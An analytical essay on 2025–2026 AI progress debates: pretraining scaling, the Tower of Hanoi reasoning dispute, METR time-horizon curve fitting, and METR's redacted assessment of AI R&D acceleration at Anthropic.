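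Reasoning models also offered a way to improve with less compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, companies had stopped scaling pretraining because, for the time being, they could make more progress by using the same chips for reasoning. Compute was the scarce input, but companies changed how they used it because of a new method.

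A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that the largest training systems grow about twelvefold every two years. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 had only about three times the compute of the better models it competed with in early 2025, while the systems planned for 2028 to 2030 would provide at least 120 times GPT-4.5's compute. The commenter thought it unreasonable to judge the effect of the larger increase from that of the smaller one.

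All of these arguments rely on training compute that the companies have not disclosed. The available figures differ a good deal in quality.

| Model | Training compute, operations | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from leaked chip numbers |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 3 × 10^26 | The commenter's estimate, assuming 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% of peak speed |
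| GPT-5 (2025) | less pretraining than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| xAI's largest run by late 2025 | from about 10^26 to 10^27 | Conflicting outside estimates |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 10^27 | Speculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, from Anthropic's total supply |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Statement by Anthropic |

If the diagnosis was right, large new pretraining runs should have ended the stall once the big data centres opened, and You expected no run of 10^27 operations until 2027. But the loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, and Anthropic's account of its own models doesn't fit the prediction either. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, often much less. That is under a third of the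 estimate for GPT-4.5, yet these models score about forty points higher.

Compute for experiments could still have been the bottleneck, as it was for LeCun's group in 1989. You told Transformer that companies were spending a great deal of their total compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. More chips in 2025 may have led to better recipes in 2026, even if no single run was enormous.

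### Ord's three questions

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, thinks that people in this dispute were often answering different questions. He separates three things:

- **Scaling laws**: how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow.
- **Growth in training compute**: how much more compute frontier developers use for pretraining each year.
- **The value of scaling**: how much practical benefit each tenfold increase brings.

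Ord accepts that the scaling laws may hold without a kink in the curve. He argues that yearly growth in pretraining compute fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase also became less useful, perhaps because developers had already trained on all the books. He estimates that together these changes roughly halved how much pretraining scale contributes to AI progress, and calls this "at least a temporary slump, and may be permanent".

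One objection to Ord is that companies held back very large models because they were too expensive to run, a reason unrelated to how well pretraining works. Ord counts that expense as part of the explanation for the stall. This is reasonable, since a model that nobody can afford to use brings little practical benefit, although better hardware could lower the expense.

Ord's claim that compute grew more slowly has held up well. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, many leading models of 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, three years after its release. The evidence that scaling became less valuable is weaker, because GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its estimated compute implied. Ord also limits his argument to adding more chips. He welcomes progress from better pretraining methods, which he compares to adding researchers. If the fall in loss during 2026 came from such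 methods, it doesn't contradict his account of the stall.

### How much of Mythos Preview's gain came from scale?

Mythos Preview was the first model to make many observers think pretraining had recovered. On a chart Anthropic published, it scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about half a year.

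Greenblatt thought that larger or better pretraining was responsible for much of the jump. If Mythos Preview used ten times the compute of Opus 4.6, the calculation used for GPT-4.5 gives a gain of 7 or 8 points, which would explain the whole jump by scale alone. If the two models used similar amounts, scale would explain none of it. Anthropic has not published the compute used for either model, and McCandlish claimed only "most," so Mythos Preview could be an exception.

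Two other facts suggest that size mattered. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models, larger than Opus. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and its scores fell on the old trend. If Anthropic had found a better recipe that worked at any size, Opus 4.7 might have shown some of the benefit, unless the recipe came too late for it.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said AI tools had not contributed significantly. It said the details were too sensitive to publish, though it showed more of them to outside reviewers. This account is compatible with a large scale-up, because a bigger training run usually needs new techniques to work at all. The gains probably came from both research and scale, but nobody outside the company can say in what proportion.

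Laboratories have a stake in how their success is explained. Amodei said in 2024 that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Sutskever had a stake too, because his new company had less money and fewer chips than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less. The 2026 disclosures deserve somewhat more trust than ordinary publicity, because they revealed useful information to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing at "a real cost to itself". But OpenAI chose the test data, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

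### Scaling in late 2026

The claim that scaling is running out persisted after the slowdown. In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the first of the report's main findings is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks new high-quality data is scarce and frontier compute too expensive, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to take over.

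Twelve days later OpenAI published its losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. Anthropic's loss, which it measures on different data, fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. The internal model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index, 7 points above Fable 5.2.

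If AI100 is read as saying that pretraining has stopped improving, these results contradict it. The panel's narrower claim about scale is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from another Stanford project, found that capabilities were "advancing quickly", and AI100 called the pace of the past five years unprecedented. The panel's prediction of smarter algorithms fits Anthropic's statement that many of its best models use modest amounts of compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz also thinks a very large part of the speed-up comes from using compute more efficiently.

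Voss's claim that frontier models gain less and less per unit of compute is harder to defend. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. A chart of loss against training compute, instead of against dates, would settle the matter. Raschka asked for one as soon as OpenAI published its figures, but neither company has released it.

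Loss is an imperfect measure of progress too. OpenAI's index scores did not speed up as much as its loss did, and Kaplan warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost if regulators or rivals used it to set limits. Pachocki proposes such limits, which companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the loss curve flattens in 2027, forecasters will first have to ask whether companies slowed down on purpose, and only then look for a limit in the method or the inputs.

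## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: reasoning failure or too few tokens and tools?

Outsiders could not settle the argument about pretraining by experiment because they could not retrain GPT-4.5 with more chips or better text. In June 2025 a similar argument began over the Tower of Hanoi, but this time anyone with access to the models could change one condition and see what happened.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of N disks, the player must first move the other N − 1 to the middle peg, and later move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of

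moves = 2^N − 1

Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The rule for choosing the next move is equally simple at every size.

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models at Apple on puzzles because models may have seen the questions in ordinary mathematics benchmarks during training. They also wanted to raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three puzzles:

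- **Checker Jumping**: red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space.
- **River Crossing**: actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World**: the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

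The ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models pulled ahead on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. The models also failed much shorter puzzles, such as a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, their reasoning got shorter as the puzzles got harder.

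Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. They expected following a recipe to be much easier than inventing one, but the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as they had without it. They concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", meaning that the method itself may be the limit.

### Did the models run out of room?

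Developers cap the number of tokens a model can write in one reply, and its reasoning counts towards the cap. This limit is an input at the time of use, like the time allowed in an exam. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison took the result to mean that the models ran out of output tokens.

Opus and Lawsen (2025) made the best-known case for that explanation in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and his co-author was Anthropic's model Claude Opus. They cited outputs that stopped partway with a remark that the pattern continues and the list would be too long. They also calculated that a full list of moves would exceed the token limits beyond seven or eight disks, which is where the collapse occurred.

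The calculation was wrong because it allowed five tokens per move and then squared the number of moves, as if the model had to rewrite the whole list after every move. Apple's prompt asked for one list in the final answer. The formula also gives a maximum of six disks for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 and seven for OpenAI's o3-mini, not the sizes in the note. In a corrected version, Lawsen allows ten tokens per move and concedes that the collapse came well before the limits. The Decoder reported that Lawsen described the note as a joke filled with errors and called seeing it go viral "kind of scary".

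With ten tokens per move, the lists compare with the limits of the time as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1) | Share of 100,000 (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 10% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 41% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 82% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 328% |

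No model in the study could have written out the fifteen-disk solution within its token limit, so a score of zero there is not evidence about reasoning. The token limit is a weaker explanation for failures at eight disks. Reasoning uses tokens too, and Apple's prompt told the models to write a complete list of moves for every solution they considered, but 64,000 tokens have room for 25 complete eight-disk lists. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, made a similar calculation with eight tokens per move. They correctly put the limit at about 13 disks, but then said this matched the reported failures, which had begun with five or six fewer disks.

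In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first illegal move occurred. It was typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, making an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. Its output continued with invalid moves and ended at move 63 of 127 with the claim that every disk had reached the target peg.

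Length might still have hurt performance indirectly. A replication that Mowshowitz quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* found that above about seven disks, Claude Sonnet stopped working through the steps and instead stated the algorithm and went straight to the answer. If the prospect of a long answer causes this, asking for short answers should prevent it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. The experiment was small, with ten attempts at each size, but it is good evidence that the output limit did not cause the collapse at that size.

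### River crossings with no solution

Opus and Lawsen were right about the river-crossing puzzles. If the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet Apple scored the models as failing those puzzles. No improvement in the models could have raised that score, so this part of the apparent collapse was caused by a limit of the test.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs. That fairly defends their result for those models, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any solvable puzzle using a two-person boat, the size Shojaee's team had used for three pairs. The early failure was therefore specific to particular models rather than common to all reasoning models.

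Gemini also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this requires no search. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mistakenly treat crossings with more than five pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible, as having many solutions.

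### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues, who worked at the drug company Pfizer, pointed out that a nearly reliable model will still fail a long enough task. If each move is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

chance of a perfect solution = p^(number of moves)

With 99.99 per cent reliability, the chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks is only 44 per cent.

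Shojaee and colleagues answered this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always pick its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. It collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. This is a weak reply because the most probable token can also be wrong, so removing the randomness doesn't stop errors from accumulating.

Their other data support a better reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95 per cent, its error rate was about 0.17 per cent per move, and at that rate it would have solved eight disks about 65 per cent of the time. But its accuracy fell to almost nothing, so it must have made more errors per move in the larger puzzles.

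The failures in Apple's tests could come from the number of disks or the length of the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, separated the two by using a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the models had no code tools. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. This suggests that the failures in Apple's tests came from the growing text of a single long answer, though the comparison is indirect because Meyerson and colleagues used different models and prompts.

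They then added voting. The system asked for the same move several times until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. In the simplest case, where the right answer competes with one wrong one, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose p, the chance of getting a move right, is 0.999. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, so a system without voting would make about a thousand errors. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of error falls to about one in a billion per move, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9 per cent. The real system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and finished all the moves without an error.

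Meyerson's system was more a change of method than an increase in tokens. People supplied the strategy and split the task, and an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next. Splitting the task was not enough alone. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that reported the new position. Both models collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, often because they got stuck in loops. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and every call included the full history of earlier moves, which Meyerson's system left out.

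Measuring difficulty by the number of disks also makes steady progress look like a hard limit. If a model's error rate per move is constant, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 0.69 / (error rate) moves without an error.

| Error rate per move | Moves completed half the time | Largest puzzle that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 6 disks |
| 0.1% | 693 | 9 disks |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 12 disks |

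A model that became ten times more reliable would gain only three disks.

### Programs instead of moves

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the list of moves itself. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, while the list would need about 330,000, but they admitted that they had run too few trials for firm statistics. The test shows that the models could state the procedure correctly. Apple's test with the algorithm in the prompt had already suggested that the problem was not that the models didn't know the procedure.

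Khan and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter, which runs the code a model writes and returns the result. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini failed a river crossing puzzle with five pairs and sometimes claimed that no solution existed. With it, o4-mini solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, after a simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, got the same puzzle wrong with the same interpreter. Tools were a missing input for o4-mini, but GPT-4o needed more than tools.

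Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested models on Apple's puzzles with a Python interpreter and with a scratchpad, which lets a model save its progress and continue in another reply. With the same tools, reasoning models beat ordinary models at every level of difficulty, and solved some river crossings and block puzzles that they had previously failed to solve. Some puzzles were still too hard for both kinds of model.

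Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools. They argued that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about understanding, just as a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand doesn't want the software's answer. This objection is strong against the Lua test but weaker against the o4-mini result, where the model had to find and replace a faulty plan. They also doubted that a model unable to carry out long sequences of steps could write complex code. That doubt now looks wrong, since METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours.

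Still, a success with tools can't show that the unaided method has no limit. When a model writes a Hanoi program, the interpreter makes all the moves, so a model that gets one move in a hundred wrong unaided would score the same 100 per cent as one that gets one in a million wrong. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found a related effect in other problems, where a code interpreter raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points while the models' written reasoning became shallower.

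The diagnosis depends on which system a forecaster cares about. If the system can include an interpreter, the 2025 stall was an input limit, and it ended as soon as someone supplied the tool. If the model had to write every move in one reply, more tokens would not have helped at eight disks, so the models of 2025 had a method limit there, although better training might have raised that limit.

Current models usually work as agents that can run code, which makes a Tower of Hanoi of any size in this dispute what Song and colleagues call a beginner's programming exercise. Researchers who still study the unaided skill now tend to ask for short answers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) spells out a rule for ten disks and asks for only the first 30 moves, and *LEAD* (2026) includes a test that starts partway through the puzzle. The claim of a method limit has also become more specific.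 *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the limit on models that write one token at a time to compounding errors and three properties of a puzzle, including how fast its solution grows. A limit of that kind rises whenever the error rate per move falls.

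## A forecast plateau and a measured acceleration in 2026

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI capabilities might already be levelling off. Nine months later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The first claim used METR's time horizons and the second used a benchmark index. Both relied on trend lines through a few recent models, which can show that the rate of progress changed but not why.

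### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task by how long skilled people take to do it, which avoids the problem with counting disks. By 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, most of them software work such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR timed software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, this is the cube root of their product, or 60 minutes. For the 29 per cent of tasks with too few valid attempts, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

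AI systems get the same instructions, work alone and attempt each task several times. METR records only whether the AI succeeds, not how long it takes, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours.

METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

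t = 2^(α / β)

If α is 4.2 and β is 0.7, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. Each halving of the task length adds 0.7 to the right side, so this system succeeds 33 per cent of the time on 128-minute tasks, 67 per cent on 32-minute tasks and 80 per cent on 16-minute tasks. Because some tasks are variants of one another, METR sorts its tasks into 79 families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

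METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The line in METR's original study implied that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### An S-curve through fifteen models

METR's researchers had also tried an S-curve, and reported that its inflection lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, got a different answer from METR's data. They used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve has the form

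horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−x))

where x rises steadily with the release date. The best fit put the inflection, the date when the curve is steepest, at 6 June 2025.

That date implies a rough ceiling for the curve, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. METR had estimated a horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and a little under two hours for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection date passes within about a quarter of an hour of every estimate for a 2025 model in the sample.

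Progress really had slowed. Between o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the horizon roughly quadrupled, from about 22 minutes to about 92. In the next seven months it less than doubled, to about 162 minutes.

The S-curve also fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against 18. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and her colleagues chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes. METR had fitted a straight line to logarithms, which treats an error of a factor of two as equally serious for a weak model and a strong one. A curve can be wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, and barely increase its error in minutes. The fit therefore depends mostly on the newest few models.

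Ge and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They had too few models to hold any back as a test, so they judged each curve on the data they had fitted it to. They warned that the errors of curves fitted in different ways are not directly comparable, and that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. They said their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

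### What happened to the ceiling

METR's later estimates were well above 200 minutes.

| Model | Released | Time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 | | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | at least 4.8 |

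Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the sample, and METR had published its estimate for the model by the end of December. The estimate was already above the ceiling, though its interval included the ceiling. For Mythos Preview, even the bottom of the interval is two and a half times the ceiling. METR enlarged its task suite in early 2026, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

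The exponential forecast was also too low. A time horizon that started at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level and doubled every seven months would have reached a little over four hours in April 2026, while the S-curve would have reached about three. Both were far below METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, so the S-curve's failure does not show that the old exponential was right.

### Two curves multiplied

The same paper has a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology added to a base model:

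horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for a model without reasoning training. On this account, base ability grew quickly until companies could no longer afford to scale it, and reasoning then became the main source of growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

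Multiplying the curves can make a series of short-lived advances look like one exponential. For example, three technologies might have S-curves that start one after another. Early on, all three grow by the same factor each year, so their product grows by that factor cubed. When the first flattens, the product grows by the factor squared, and when the second flattens, by the factor alone. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this. The product keeps growing until the last curve passes its inflection, then levels off unless someone invents another technology.

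The theorem takes the number of technologies as given, so it doesn't predict whether researchers will invent another, which is what a forecaster wants to know. The ceiling on base ability is also questionable. A logistic curve makes the ceiling permanent, but Ge and her colleagues attribute the plateau to the prohibitive cost of scaling, which is a shortage of an input and could end. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026.

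Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used the same division and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate trends for reasoning and ordinary models described them best. Predicting left-out results is a stronger test than the one Ge and her colleagues could run, but it cannot show whether the reasoning trend will slow later.

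The second model's predicted inflection date for the reasoning curve has been hard to check against time horizons. The last point on METR's original chart was Mythos Preview, in May 2026, a month before that date.

### Five long tasks

METR gave the Mythos Preview estimate as a minimum because it had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough. Only five of the 228 were 16 hours or longer.

Suppose two systems have the same β as before, 0.7, but one has a horizon of 16 hours and the other 32. The second can do tasks twice as long, but the two would score almost the same on the suite.

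| Tasks | Expected successes, 16-hour horizon | Expected successes, 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks of one hour | 94 | 97 |
| 5 tasks of 16 hours | 2.5 | 3.3 |

A scoring flaw in a few short tasks, or one long task that happens to suit a system, could reverse the order. Repeated attempts help little because they use the same five tasks.

The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is about 19 months of progress. If METR had plotted its best estimate for each new model, and these had clustered just above 16 hours, an S-curve would have fitted the chart very well, but its ceiling would have reflected the limits of the tasks rather than of the models.

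METR's task suite was itself short of inputs, because longer tasks are expensive to add. Having four people attempt one 16-hour task takes 64 hours of skilled work, even if they all succeed, and METR needs many such tasks.

### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's scale has uneven steps as well as too few long tasks. To show that AI finds tasks of 2 to 30 minutes almost equally hard, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian replaced log2(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, which can flatten or steepen but can never fall:

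ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t))

METR had tried flexible curves before, but it fitted a separate one for each AI system, and they predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all 26 systems, so every system's results helped to shape it. They fitted their models to four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted all of it. Their curves predicted the data better than METR's formula did.

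In a second model, each task has its own difficulty, which depends on its length, its family and chance, so a 20-minute task can be harder than a 40-minute one.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1-preview had one of about 22 minutes in September 2024. Both were on the flat stretch of the curve. METR's chart therefore overstates progress in those years relative to 2025, when the leading models were past the flat stretch and each doubling was harder. This weakens the case for a plateau in 2025.

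The uneven scale probably did not cause the apparent inflection. It would have produced a slowdown at a horizon of about 30 minutes, which the leading models reached in late 2024, but the horizon was rising quickly then. The S-curve bends half a year later, at about 100 minutes.

Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither their models nor METR's formula uses release dates, which are added only when someone draws the chart. A better formula also cannot make up for the lack of long tasks.

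### A speed-up at Anthropic

When a capability improves faster than before, the cause could likewise be a better method, more of some input, or a change in the test. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

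METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The assessment's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

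The estimate depends a good deal on how an analyst handles the data.

| Choice | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case part of the later rise was catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case rivals' scores made the industry's earlier progress look better than it was and 1.4 is too low.

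The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' results alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only with unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

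### Ruling out training compute

METR had access to Anthropic's internal figures for training compute in each domain, including pretraining and reinforcement learning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the change would have had to be. If compute had been adding 2 doublings a year and algorithms 1.5, a 1.9-fold speed-up needs

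1.9 × 3.5 = 6.65 doublings a year

If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, compute would have to supply 5.15 doublings a year, or about 35-fold growth. A change that large would be obvious in internal records. Anthropic's public statements fit METR's conclusion, since the company has said that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That qualification matters because the largest public jump came with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify there to human research.

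Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of what it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

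Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how redactions can change what outsiders believe. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said exceeding 2 was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

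The cause of the speed-up matters to Anthropic's safety policy as well as to forecasters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. Progress must be running, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

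### Late reasoning training

After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration could be explained without AI assistance, because Anthropic had simply repeated OpenAI's experience a year later. The frontier of Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, and the trend has been close to a straight line since, as OpenAI's was after 2024.

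Each company has sped up only once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning training, the frontier would now be moving at about four times its original rate, which it is not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning.

The argument gives good reason to doubt any attribution that rests on the index alone, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why progress stayed fast through 2026, because a new training method usually brings its easiest gains first, although the OpenAI trend did not fade quickly either. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the pace are redacted.

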